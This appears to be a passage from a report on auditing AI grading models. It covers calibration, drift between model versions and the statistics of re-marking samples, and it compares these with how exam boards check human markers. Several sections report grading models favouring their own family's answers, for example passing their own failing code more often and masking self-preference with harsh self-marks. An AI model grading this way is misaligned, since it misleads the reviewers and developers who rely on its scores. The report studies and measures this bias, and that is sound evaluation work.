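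Averaging the 12 grading models would not have solved the problem either, since 11 of them marked below the human scores. By the audit's figures, the average would still be about 88 points too low.

### Calibration and changes of version

If severity were the only error, a reviewer could measure the average difference on some human-marked essays and add it back. Sunkavalli tested this correction after the pre-registered study, using anchor essays to calibrate the models and other essays to check the result.

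| Calibration | Average error (ENEM points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Fixed correction from 10 anchor essays | 167 |
| Fixed correction from 30 anchor essays | 162 |
| Fixed correction from 100 anchor essays | 160 |
| Linear correction from 100 anchor essays, which also adjusts the spread | 154 |

So 30 to 100 anchors are enough to get most of the benefit of a fixed correction, but most of the error remains. The models still rank the essays differently from the human scorers, and some of that difference may come from mistakes in the human scores. Hardy, in *All that Glitters*, warns that common measures of label quality can miss errors in "gold" human labels. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) adds that correcting a model's labels to match noisy human labels moves the results towards the wrong value.

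The remaining error matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. After a fixed correction from 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

A calibration can also stop working when the provider replaces the model. Average marks rose by 45 points between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 with Sonnet 4.6. They fell by 19 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, rose by 125 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite, and fell by 71 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. In simulations, having both versions mark the same 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

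### Two null results and a reversal

In the audit, agreement with human scores changed measurably in four of the five pairs. This did not support Sunkavalli's prediction that a new version could change severity while agreement stayed the same, which would be dangerous for anyone who monitors only agreement. A reviewer can therefore treat a drop in agreement as a sign that something has changed, but cannot tell the direction of the change from the drop alone.

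The other null result concerns the ranking of grading models by their agreement with human scores. After Sunkavalli corrected for severity, 16 pairs of models changed places. The largest change was 0.029 in weighted kappa, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance across so many comparisons. The test could have missed smaller effects. It also ranked only the graders, so it does not show whether severity affects the ranking of the systems they grade.

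The models showed more halo than trained raters in the planned analysis, but less when both marked the same essays. Halo here means the correlation between marks for different criteria after adjustment for essay quality. In the planned analysis, it averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the raters, but the models had marked Portuguese essays and the raters English ones. After an outside reviewer pointed this out, Sunkavalli had the models mark the English essays on the same criteria as the raters. The models' median was 0.19 on one set of essays, where the two raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another, where the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges that the second check might not have been ordered if the first result had been negative. In a separate test on six models, marking each criterion in its own call cut the median halo from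 0.31 to 0.16.

The evidence on bunching has a similar problem. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. Part of this difference would appear even without bunching, because the human probably marked some of the lowest-scoring essays too harshly and some of the highest-scoring ones too generously. Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the models' marks with the other rater's. Bunching appeared in two of the four sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the other.

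All the marking ran through one platform, Amazon Bedrock, and replies were limited to 100 tokens (word fragments), so the models could not write a long justification before giving a mark. The results may not apply to graders that reason at length, or to AI outputs such as code and agent transcripts. Rewording the rubric also considerably changed the models' order of severity in English but barely changed it in Portuguese.

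Other studies also suggest that severity depends on the particular combination of model and task. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol shifted the average marks of four grading models by 22 to 46 points out of 100. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of marks for English writing, reports that one language model matched a human expert in overall severity. A reviewer therefore has to measure severity on the evaluation under review, using the rubric and model version that produced its scores.

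### Preference for a model's own family

Developers often grade their models with a language model from the same family. If such graders favour answers from related models, the developer's scores will be too high. But a model may also rank its own answers first because they are the best, and a simple comparison can't distinguish this from bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, demonstrate this with four families of open models that chose between pairs of answers. Graders from the Qwen family gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than they gave other families' answers, on average. For Yi, the difference was −0.4 points. Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest. Comparing different graders on the same family's answers removes this difference in quality:

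| Support for the family's answers | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| From graders of the same family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| From graders of the other families | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Difference in percentage points | 7.6 | 7.6 |

By this measure, graders from all four families favoured their own family's text, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may explain this, because text from a grader's own family was about twice as probable, per token, under that grader. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect shrank by 61%, although such an adjustment can't prove that familiarity was the cause.

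*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the same principle with newer models. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed it, out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 200 of the questions, adding the models' names reduced the average only from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding names does little to prevent the bias.

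Harsh marking can also hide a model's preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other models did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This is possible if it marked its competitors' answers even more harshly. A reviewer who saw only the marks it gave itself would have concluded that it was hard on itself.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to graders' uncertainty on hard questions. Holding the answers fixed does not fully address this objection, because the other graders may be the ones who are wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians' judgements.

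Tasks with verifiable answers provide a stricter test of self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether code would pass specific tests, then ran the tests to check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing if the code was its own than if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5's own failures may have been harder to spot, so the paper grouped the tasks by how often all the graders were right. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, where 1 would mean no bias. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, and how much depends on the grader.

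On HealthBench, a medical test without verifiable answers, Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference. After adjusting for each grader's general severity, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, which can be enough to change the order of leading models. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for theirs.

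### Longer answers and mixed panels

Grading models may also favour length. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places better, even after adjustment for the model that wrote it. Longer answers may deserve better ranks because they are more complete, so this doesn't establish a bias. The same paper cites stronger evidence of bias from an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores when researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

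Using graders from several model families reduces self-preference. In another test by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of models from five families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but some bias remained. Awuni and colleagues found that departing from an equal balance of families changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons between two answers.

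## What a sample of re-marked outputs can detect

If an expert needs six minutes to mark an output, marking 10,000 outputs takes 1,000 hours. Reviewers therefore usually re-mark a sample and use it to estimate the grader's errors on the rest. The estimate is trustworthy under three conditions:

- The reviewer draws the sample at random from the complete log. Someone who re-marks only the passes, perhaps to look for cheating, can find wrong passes but no wrong fails, so any grader that makes mistakes will look lenient.
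- The experts who re-mark the outputs don't see the grader's marks, because people tend to keep a mark they can see.
- The experts' marks are sound enough to serve as reference marks.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grading model passes 62% of 10,000 outputs. A reviewer draws 200 of them at random, and experts mark these blind:

| | Experts: pass | Experts: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
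| Grader: pass | 104 | 16 | 120 |
| Grader: fail | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The grader passes 60% of the sample and the experts pass 54%, so the grader is six percentage points too lenient. Subtracting this from the published rate of 62% gives 56%. This is higher than the experts' 54% because the grader passes a smaller share of the sample than of the full log, which suggests that the sampled outputs are slightly weaker than average.

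Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If f is the grader's mark and Y is the reference mark, its general form is

corrected mean = (mean of f over all outputs) + (mean of Y − f over the re-marked outputs)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass/fail marks this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, meaning it is right on average over many random samples. The proof assumes that the choice of outputs for re-marking doesn't depend on either mark.

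A single sample can still be unlucky. The variance of the corrected rate is

variance = p(1 − p)/N + v/n

where p is the grader's pass rate, N is the number of outputs it marked, n is the number of re-marks, and v is the variance of the difference between the two marks. That difference is +1 for the 8% of outputs that only the grader passes, −1 for the 2% that only the experts pass, and 0 for the rest. So v = 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the variance is 0.62 × 0.38/10,000 + 0.0964/200, or about 0.0005. The square root is 2.25 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.4 points. The experts' marks alone would have a margin of 6.9 points, and the experts would have to mark about 490 outputs to bring it down to 4.4.

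Nearly all of the 4.4-point margin comes from the second term, so running the grading model on many more outputs would barely reduce it. If the reader only wants to know the pass rate in this log, the first term disappears and the margin is 4.3 points.

These margins assume blind marking. If the experts had seen the grader's marks and kept half of those they would otherwise have changed, the grader would seem three points too lenient instead of six, and the corrected rate would be 59%. The margin would also shrink to 3.2 points because the two sets of marks would disagree less, so the worse estimate would look more precise.

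### How much the grader's marks help

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for cases where the grader has marked far more outputs than the experts. Using the grader's marks reduces the number of expert marks needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. In the example, the correlation is 0.80, so the reduction is about 64%. In large samples, no other unbiased method can reduce the number further if the grader's marks are the only extra information.

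Weaker graders save far fewer expert marks. The 12 grading models that Sunkavalli audited correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, which would save 22% to 31% of the expert marks. These savings require a tuned version of the method, which gives the grader's marks less weight when they predict the experts' marks poorly. With the plain version, the estimate is less precise than one based on the experts' marks alone if the grader's marks are as spread out as the experts' but correlate with them below 0.5. In the example, tuning changes the result only slightly, to a corrected rate of 55.6% with a margin of 4.2 points.

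*LLMs Judging LLMs*, a 2025 paper on ranking language models with imperfect graders, tested its method on benchmarks with known answers. When 5% of the outputs had reference marks, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 89% of the time on GPQA, 95% on MMLU Pro and 89.5% on Omni-MATH. These figures are uncertain, but a reviewer with few re-marks should probably treat the calculated margin of error as slightly too narrow.

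An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the grader's two error rates. In the example, the grader passes 104 of the 108 outputs that deserve a pass, a rate q₁ of 0.963, and fails 76 of the 92 that deserve a fail, a rate q₀ of 0.826. The corrected pass rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.62 + 0.826 − 1) / (0.826 + 0.963 − 1) = 56.5%

Its margin is about 5.2 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

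The Rogan–Gladen formula can still be useful when the reviewer re-marked one model's outputs and wants to correct another's score. Suppose 90% of the second model's outputs deserve to pass and the grader makes each kind of error at the same rate as before. It wrongly passes 17.4% of the 10% that deserve to fail, which adds 1.7 points to the score, and wrongly fails 3.7% of the other 90%, which removes 3.3. The grader was six points too lenient to the first model but is 1.6 points too severe to the second. Subtracting six points from the second model's score would therefore increase the error, while the formula would recover the correct 90%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes this kind of correction and emphasises that it can work even when the re-marked outputs differ from the rest.

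However, the error rates may differ between the two models. A grader that favours its own model family will wrongly pass more of that family's outputs. A reviewer who suspects this has to re-mark a sample from each model.

### The number of re-marks needed to detect a bias

A reviewer planning a sample has to decide how small a bias it should be able to reveal. For a bias of size b, the number of re-marks is

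n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / b²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the sample will detect a bias of this size four times out of five. For a bias of six points, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0964/0.0036, or about 210 re-marked outputs.

| Target | Share of outputs on which grader and experts disagree | Re-marks |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 6 points | 10% | 210 |
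| Bias of 3 points | 10% | 860 |
| Bias of 6 points | 30% | 650 |
| Bias that differs by 6 points between two equal groups | 10% | 840 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of re-marks needed to detect it, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the bias. Random disagreement between the grader and the experts also raises the number, whichever side causes it. If careless mistakes by the experts raised disagreement from 10% to 14%, detecting a six-point bias would take about 300 re-marks instead of 210.

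The last row applies when a grader may be more lenient to one developer's model than to another's. Each model accounts for half of the re-marks, so the estimate of leniency for each has twice the variance of an estimate from the full sample, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. A sample large enough to establish general leniency can therefore be much too small to show whether the leniency affects the ranking.

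In the example, the 200 re-marks reveal a bias. If the grader were unbiased, its 20 disagreements with the experts would split 16 to 4 or more unevenly only about 1% of the time. But if the true bias had been three points, 200 re-marks would have missed it 73% of the time. A reviewer who finds no significant bias should also report the margin, so that readers can see how large a bias the sample could have missed.

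Some studies express the bias as a fraction d of the standard deviation of the differences. Ansari and colleagues calculated that detecting self-preference with d = 0.30 and 90% power would take about 119 paired observations. The six-point bias in the example has a d of 0.19, so detecting it with 90% power would take about 280 re-marks. Severe graders are much easier to detect. If the bias is as large as the standard deviation, the formula for 80% power gives eight re-marks.

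*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) looked for the smallest sample of real essay marks that could reveal a bias. It began with five essays and added five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average bias excluded zero. On the ELLIPSE essays, where the marks averaged about one point too low, the direction of the bias was highly consistent. In other cases, the interval still included zero after all the essays had been added. The reported sample sizes may be too small, because checking after every five essays and stopping at the first significant result gives many chances of a false alarm. A reviewer who checks repeatedly needs a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks.

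The number of outputs a reviewer re-marks matters much more than their share of the log. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models' answers, checked its grading model against human ratings on 198 outputs, a 5% sample. In an evaluation with 400 outputs, 5% would be 20. But all 198 came from one model, GPT-4o mini, so the check couldn't detect whether the grader treated other models' outputs differently.

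### Rare errors

Some errors are so rare that they hardly change the average, but still matter. For example, a grader might occasionally mark instructions for making a weapon as harmless. If an error affects a share p of the outputs, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of outputs, re-marking a random sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If it affects one output in 1,000, the same chance requires 2,995 re-marks. Both figures assume that the experts recognise the error whenever they see it. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, finding the 1% error with the same chance requires 373 re-marks instead of 299.

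By the same formula, if a reviewer re-marks 200 outputs and finds no dangerous output that the grader called harmless, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that such errors affect less than 1.5% of outputs. A log of 10,000 outputs could still contain almost 150 such errors.

A reviewer who finds one example of an error learns little about how common it is. If the reviewer finds exactly one in a sample of 299 re-marked outputs, the 95% interval for the error's rate runs from about 0.01% to nearly 2%. The example does prove that the grader can make this mistake, and the reviewer can then search the log for similar outputs.

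Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a working system at Netflix in which language models write short explanations of why a film or series might suit a viewer, and grading models reject the bad ones. During experiments, the graders checked hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people rated about 300. A random sample of that size would very probably include an error that affects 1% of explanations, but would usually miss one that affects one in 1,000, which could still be hundreds of explanations a week.

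### Stratified and targeted samples

A reviewer can divide the log into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. To estimate a figure for the whole log, the reviewer then needs to weight each stratum's result by its share of the log.

In the example, the experts overturned 16 of the grader's 120 passes and 4 of its 80 fails. A reviewer mainly interested in wrongful fails might instead re-mark 60 passes and 140 fails. At the same error rates, the experts would overturn eight passes and seven fails, and the grader would appear to be only half a point too lenient. But passes make up 62% of the log and only 30% of this sample. Weighting the error rates by the shares of passes and fails in the log shows that the grader is 0.62 × 8/60 − 0.38 × 7/140, or 6.4 points, too lenient.

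When a question returns in a later exam, exam bodies sometimes have the new markers rescore answers from the earlier one. They often select these answers by their original score, for instance an equal number from each score point. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, a study from the testing organisation ETS, points out that analysts commonly and wrongly treat the rescored answers as an ordinary random sample. AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake, since a balanced set of passes and fails seems fair.

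Stratifying can also save some work. The best division puts more re-marks in strata that are large or where the grader's errors are hard to predict. In the example, this means 144 passes and 56 fails, which cuts the margin only from 4.3 to 4.1 points. The split of 60 passes and 140 fails would have raised it to 5.5. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) likewise recommends more human ratings for types of output where the grading model predicts human ratings poorly. Kim criticises the usual practice of justifying a grading model with an agreement figure, and instead calculates the number of human ratings from the power the study needs.

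Stratifying the sample is most useful when a bias is confined to one part of the log. Suppose the log covers ten equally common topics, and a grader is 20 points too lenient on one of them and unbiased on the others. The grader disagrees with the experts on 24% of outputs in that topic and 8% elsewhere. The overall bias is two points, and detecting it in a pooled sample takes about 1,870 re-marks. Testing each topic separately takes about 67 re-marks per topic, or 670 in all, even with a stricter threshold to allow for ten tests.

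*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same effect while monitoring the quality of a system's outputs. Li simulated a mild deterioration, confined to one topic, that a cheap grading model could not detect, and sent some outputs to a stronger model. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the deterioration, even when it sent 30% of the outputs to the stronger model. A monitor that tested each topic separately did detect it at the same sampling rates. Separate testing works only if the reviewer has chosen the right strata, since grouping outputs by topic may not reveal a bias that depends on length.

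Targeted sampling goes further and concentrates on outputs that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a second grading model disagrees with the first on 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs. The reviewer re-marks 100 of these and 100 of the other 9,000:

| | Outputs in log | Re-marked | Errors found | Weight per error | Estimated errors in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders disagree | 1,000 | 100 | 55 | 10 | 550 |
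| Graders agree | 9,000 | 100 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 60 | | 1,000 |

A random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 errors, so the targeted sample provides three times as many examples to study. But its raw error rate of 30% is three times too high, and the weights correct it to 10%. The five errors in the second row account for almost half of that estimate, and one more or fewer would change it by 0.9 points. If the reviewer had skipped that row because the graders agreed, almost half of the errors would have gone unnoticed, and weighting could not have corrected the estimate.

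The Netflix system uses both kinds of sample. Its benchmark held about 900 human-labelled explanations. About 54% of them were failures, a much higher share than among the explanations the system generates. The benchmark included examples that experts wrote to cover known faults, and others near the boundary between pass and fail. Kong and colleagues therefore warn that their agreement figures don't measure the rate of defects in live use.

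Enriching the benchmark with bad explanations allows a more precise estimate of how many the grader catches. Suppose only 5% of live explanations were bad. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, and an estimate that the grader catches 80% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With the roughly 490 failures in the benchmark, the margin is below 4 points. However, the benchmark's failures may be harder to catch than typical ones, so a reviewer could not safely use the resulting error rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

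### Several outputs from one task

The usual formulas treat every re-mark as independent evidence. This is wrong if the grader tends to make the same mistake on every output from a task, for instance because the task's rubric is ambiguous.

Suppose the 10,000 outputs come from 500 tasks with 20 attempts each. It would be convenient for the experts to learn ten tasks thoroughly and mark all 20 attempts at each, which also makes 200 re-marks. The variance then grows by a factor of

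1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of re-marks per task and r is the correlation between the grader's errors on two attempts at the same task. With r = 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 200 re-marks are worth about as much as 42 independent ones, and the 4.3-point margin becomes 9.4. A random draw of 200 outputs would have covered about 165 different tasks and largely avoided the problem, at the cost of more preparation for the experts.

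Even with a random draw, the first term in the variance formula is too small for readers who want to know how the system would do on other tasks. Twenty attempts at one task give less information about tasks in general than single attempts at 20 tasks. If success on two attempts at the same task has a correlation of 0.5, the margin of the corrected rate rises from 4.4 points to about 5.3.

When several experts mark the same outputs, the number of marks can similarly overstate the sample size. Two experts who each mark the same 200 outputs produce 400 marks, but the sample is still 200 outputs. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021) note in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* that analyses of exam scores can underestimate uncertainty when they treat repeated ratings as independent.

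The published score may also use a different unit from the marks. If a developer reports the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed, a reviewer can't directly apply a correction calculated for the pass rate of single attempts. Search engine evaluations have the same problem, because people label individual documents while the metric scores each query. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to that case. A reviewer of an AI evaluation can avoid this problem by sampling whole tasks, re-marking every attempt that counts towards the score, and comparing each task's original and re-marked scores.

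### Tests of sampling plans in exam marking

Exam bodies have tested sampling plans for longer than AI evaluators have. These bodies mostly want to know which of their many human markers are unreliable, so they need a separate sample of each marker's work.

Al-Bayatti and Jones (2005), in *NAA enhancing the quality of marking project*, studied how many re-marked scripts are needed to identify an errant marker. They used marks from three assistant examiners with different levels of experience and from one simulated marker. In all four cases, the uncertainty fell in a similar way as the sample grew, and after a certain number of scripts, adding more reduced it only slightly. This is because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Going from 10 scripts to 20 reduces the uncertainty by 29%, while going from 90 to 100 reduces it by 5%. More experienced examiners needed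 fewer scripts, as expected if their marks vary less around the reference.

Exam boards can also use seed items, which are answers with a known reference mark that they mix unannounced into a marker's normal work. Seeds keep the check blind, and one set of reference marks can serve for many markers. But each marker sees only a few. If a person marks 400 outputs as pass or fail, 20 of which are seeds, and is as lenient as the grader in the example, the chance of detecting the six-point bias is only 14%. Marks on a longer scale carry more information. If a marker is on average two marks too severe on an essay, and the differences from the reference marks have a standard deviation of three marks, 18 seeds give an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

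In *Identifying Errant Markers*, Pinot de Moira (2010) simulated two systems of quality control. One used seeds to compare each marker with a senior standard. The other had pairs of markers of equal rank mark the same work. Pairing markers requires no reference marks, but a disagreement doesn't show which marker is wrong.

Pinot de Moira's models also suggest that splitting an exam paper's questions among different markers reduces the effect of systematic differences between the markers, and that the benefit for the whole paper depends on the number of questions. An AI evaluation that uses one grading model for every output gets none of this benefit, so a sample has to detect errors that would partly cancel out across a team of human markers.

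In back-reading, also called back scoring, an experienced marker checks marks that others have already given. If the checker can see those marks, the comparison is open to the bias that Morin and colleagues found and will tend to understate the errors. Double scoring avoids this if the second marker cannot see the first marks. Song and colleagues simulated exams under 144 combinations of conditions, including different numbers of biased or erratic markers. Marker errors made the estimates of candidates' ability substantially less accurate, and double scoring recovered some of the lost accuracy. The markers were simulated with known faults, so the results show what double scoring can achieve when the statistical assumptions hold.

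A quality-control system can also choose each check based on what earlier checks have shown about the marker. Wang, Song and colleagues, in *Essay Selection Methods for Adaptive Rater Monitoring*, tested this with a simulated bank of essays and a bank modelled on a real one. Adaptive selection needed far fewer essays to estimate the markers' tendencies. But in Li's experiment, sending more outputs to the stronger grading model when signs of deterioration accumulated did no better than a fixed sampling rate at detecting the faintest changes. The results may differ because a system can look up the most informative essays in a bank, but has to predict where the errors are in a stream of new outputs.

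### Errors that no sample size reveals

Re-marking measures the difference between two sets of marks, so it can't detect an error that both contain. Suppose the grader and the experts both pass answers that cite a plausible but nonexistent source, and these make up 3% of the outputs. The true pass rate in the example is then about 53%, but the corrected estimate is still 56%. Re-marking all 10,000 outputs would remove the sampling error, but the estimate would still be three points too high.

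Re-marking doesn't detect a wrong answer key when the expert uses the same key as the grader. If the key to a chemistry question lists the wrong compound, both will fail every correct answer, and the re-marking will show perfect agreement on that question. Experts can find the error if they solve the question themselves before seeing the key, but this checks the task itself and takes longer than re-marking.

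The experts can also make the same mistake as the grader when the log contains too little information. In the flight-booking example, an expert who saw the agent's closing message but no record of the database would wrongly pass the same runs the grader did.

A sample drawn from the log can't include outputs that are missing from it. Suppose the system made 10,500 attempts, but 500 crashed or ran out of time and the harness discarded them. If those should count as failures, the pass rate is 5,600 out of 10,500, or 53.3%, and re-marking the other 10,000 wouldn't reveal this. A reviewer can sometimes notice the gap by multiplying the number of tasks by the number of attempts per task and comparing the result with the number of outputs. That doesn't help if whoever controls the log has removed whole tasks or kept only the best of several complete runs.

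## How examining boards check marking by sample

England's four main exam boards handled more than 17 million exam scripts in summer 2025, according to Ofqual (2025), and had to issue results that August. They check marking by sample because they don't have time to mark everything twice. When they find a problem, they have to decide within weeks whether to stop the examiner, change the marks or accept them, whereas a researcher who finds a bias can just report it.

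The boards check on-screen exam marking with seed items and sometimes blind double marking. They check exam marking on paper with a form of back-reading, and schools' marking of coursework through moderation.

### Seed items in live marking

Rhead and colleagues describe how the boards check examiners with seeds:

1. Before live marking begins, senior examiners choose some real candidates' answers and set a definitive mark for each.
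2. The board mixes these answers into every examiner's work at unpredictable times. They typically make up about 5% of it.
3. The examiner marks the seed without knowing that it is one and without seeing the definitive mark.
4. If the two marks differ by no more than the tolerance, the examiner carries on. If they differ by more, the board may give the examiner guidance or retraining, or stop the examiner from marking.

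The candidate who wrote the answer receives the definitive mark, so an examiner's mistake on a seed doesn't affect that candidate's mark. Ofqual adds that the boards check examiners every time they log on and at random. An examiner who fails a check must stop marking until a supervisor is confident that the examiner understands the mark scheme.

Seeds expose examiners who are often out of tolerance much faster than those who are only occasionally out. If 5% of answers are seeds, an examiner who is out of tolerance on almost every answer will fail a seed after about 20 answers on average. An examiner who is out of tolerance on one answer in ten will take about 200 answers, since 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200. Nearly all of those 200 are real candidates' answers, and about 20 of them will have been marked out of tolerance.

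The result also depends on which answers the senior examiners choose as seeds. Rhead and colleagues point out that a question worth many marks may show perfect agreement because all its seeds are blank answers, which anyone can mark correctly. Seeds that examiners often mark incorrectly may be the most useful, and a board that removed them would make its marking look better than it is.

In 2015, physics examiners marked seeds about 2.19 million times. By Rhead and colleagues' counts, 94.7% of the marks matched the definitive mark exactly, 2.7% were too low and 2.6% were too high. This is good evidence that physics examiners as a group were neither severe nor lenient, but it is little evidence about any one examiner, because equal numbers of severe and lenient examiners would produce the same balance. The boards can tell the difference only because they keep each examiner's results separate.

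### Double marking and back-reading

Some boards also have two examiners independently mark a random sample of longer answers from live work. The random selection is an advantage over seeding, where a senior examiner chooses the answers. But double marking is much rarer. The data that Rhead and colleagues collected contained about 600,000 double-marked answers and 11.8 million seeds.

The boards have two ways of settling the candidate's mark. One is to award the higher of the two marks, provided they differ by no more than the tolerance. If the examiners give 14 and 16 and the tolerance is three, the candidate gets 16, one mark more than the average. Candidates whose answers had only one marker don't get this advantage. The other way is to have a senior examiner mark second and always use the senior examiner's mark. Someone checking a grader could not use the higher mark as a reference, because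 it is always the more generous of two opinions.

When examiners mark on paper, they send samples of their marked work to a more senior examiner, who checks them. According to Ofqual, the board may adjust the marks of an examiner who is consistently off the standard. If the marking is inconsistent, the board stops the examiner and reviews everything that examiner has already marked. Adding three marks to each script corrects an examiner who is always three marks too severe, but no single adjustment can correct one who is too severe on some scripts and too generous on others.

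In a study of marking reviews, Morin and colleagues found that examiners who could see the original mark tended to keep it. Back-reading usually has the same weakness, which seeds and blind double marking avoid.

### Moderation of coursework

Coursework adds a difficulty because thousands of schools each mark their own students. The teachers in a school first agree on a common standard and submit their marks. The board then selects work from across the range of marks, and a moderator re-marks it. The aim is to bring the school's standard into line with the national one, and individual students' marks are only a means of doing this.

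*The moderation of coursework and controlled assessment* (Gill, 2015) describes how the exam board OCR checks schools' marking. The moderator starts with a small sample that includes the school's highest and lowest marks. If every mark in the sample is within tolerance, the school's marks stand. If any mark is outside tolerance, the moderator looks at more work, and then at still more if the differences follow no clear pattern.

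| Candidates at the school | Up to 5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–100 | 101–200 | Over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces seen by the end of the first stage | All | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| By the end of the second stage | All | All | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| By the end of the third stage | All | All | All | 15 | 20 | 25 |

The current rules are much the same. Under Cambridge OCR's *Moderation and regression* (2026), schools submit the work of all candidates if there are 15 or fewer, and otherwise 15, 20 or 25 pieces, depending on the size of the school. These totals match the third stage in the older table. Moderators still begin with "a small sample" and check more only if they find a problem, but the current guidance doesn't specify the size of that first sample.

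### A worked adjustment

Gill's example is a piece of coursework worth 40 marks, with a tolerance of two. The moderator re-marked 15 pieces and disagreed with the school by more than two marks on three of them. OCR then fitted a straight line to the two sets of marks, choosing the line that minimises the average squared difference between the moderator's marks and the marks it predicts:

adjusted mark = 0.84 × school mark + 3.62

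Eight of the 15 pieces show how it works:

| School mark | Moderator's mark | Line | Final mark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34 | 33.9 | 34 | −2 |
| 36 | 32 | 33.9 | 34 | −2 |
| 27 | 28 | 26.3 | 26 | −1 |
| 21 | 22 | 21.3 | 21 | 0 |
| 18 | 21 | 18.7 | 19 | +1 |
| 11 | 14 | 12.9 | 13 | +2 |
| 7 | 8 | 9.5 | 10 | +3 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.7 | 9 | +3 |

OCR applies the line only if it would move at least one mark by more than the tolerance. Here it moves the two lowest marks by three, so the whole line takes effect, including the changes of one or two marks. It applies to every candidate at the school, whether or not the moderator saw their work. (For marks in the bottom tenth of the scale, OCR replaces the line with a curve, so that a mark of zero stays at zero.)

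This school spread its marks too widely, giving too much to strong work and too little to weak work. It was neither severe nor lenient overall, since its marks and the moderator's both average 23 across the 15 pieces. A reviewer who compared only the averages, or looked only at the correlation of 0.99, would have found nothing wrong. The adjustment reduces the typical gap between the school's marks and the moderator's (the square root of the average squared difference) from 1.9 marks to 1.2.

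The adjustment can also move a student's mark away from the moderator's. The moderator thought the student with 27 marks deserved 28, but the adjustment lowered the mark to 26. *Moderation of Centre Assessed work* (2025), from OxfordAQA, a board that offers exams abroad, gives an example with a larger gap. The school gave a student 49 and the moderator thought the work was worth 46, but the adjustment raised the mark to 52.

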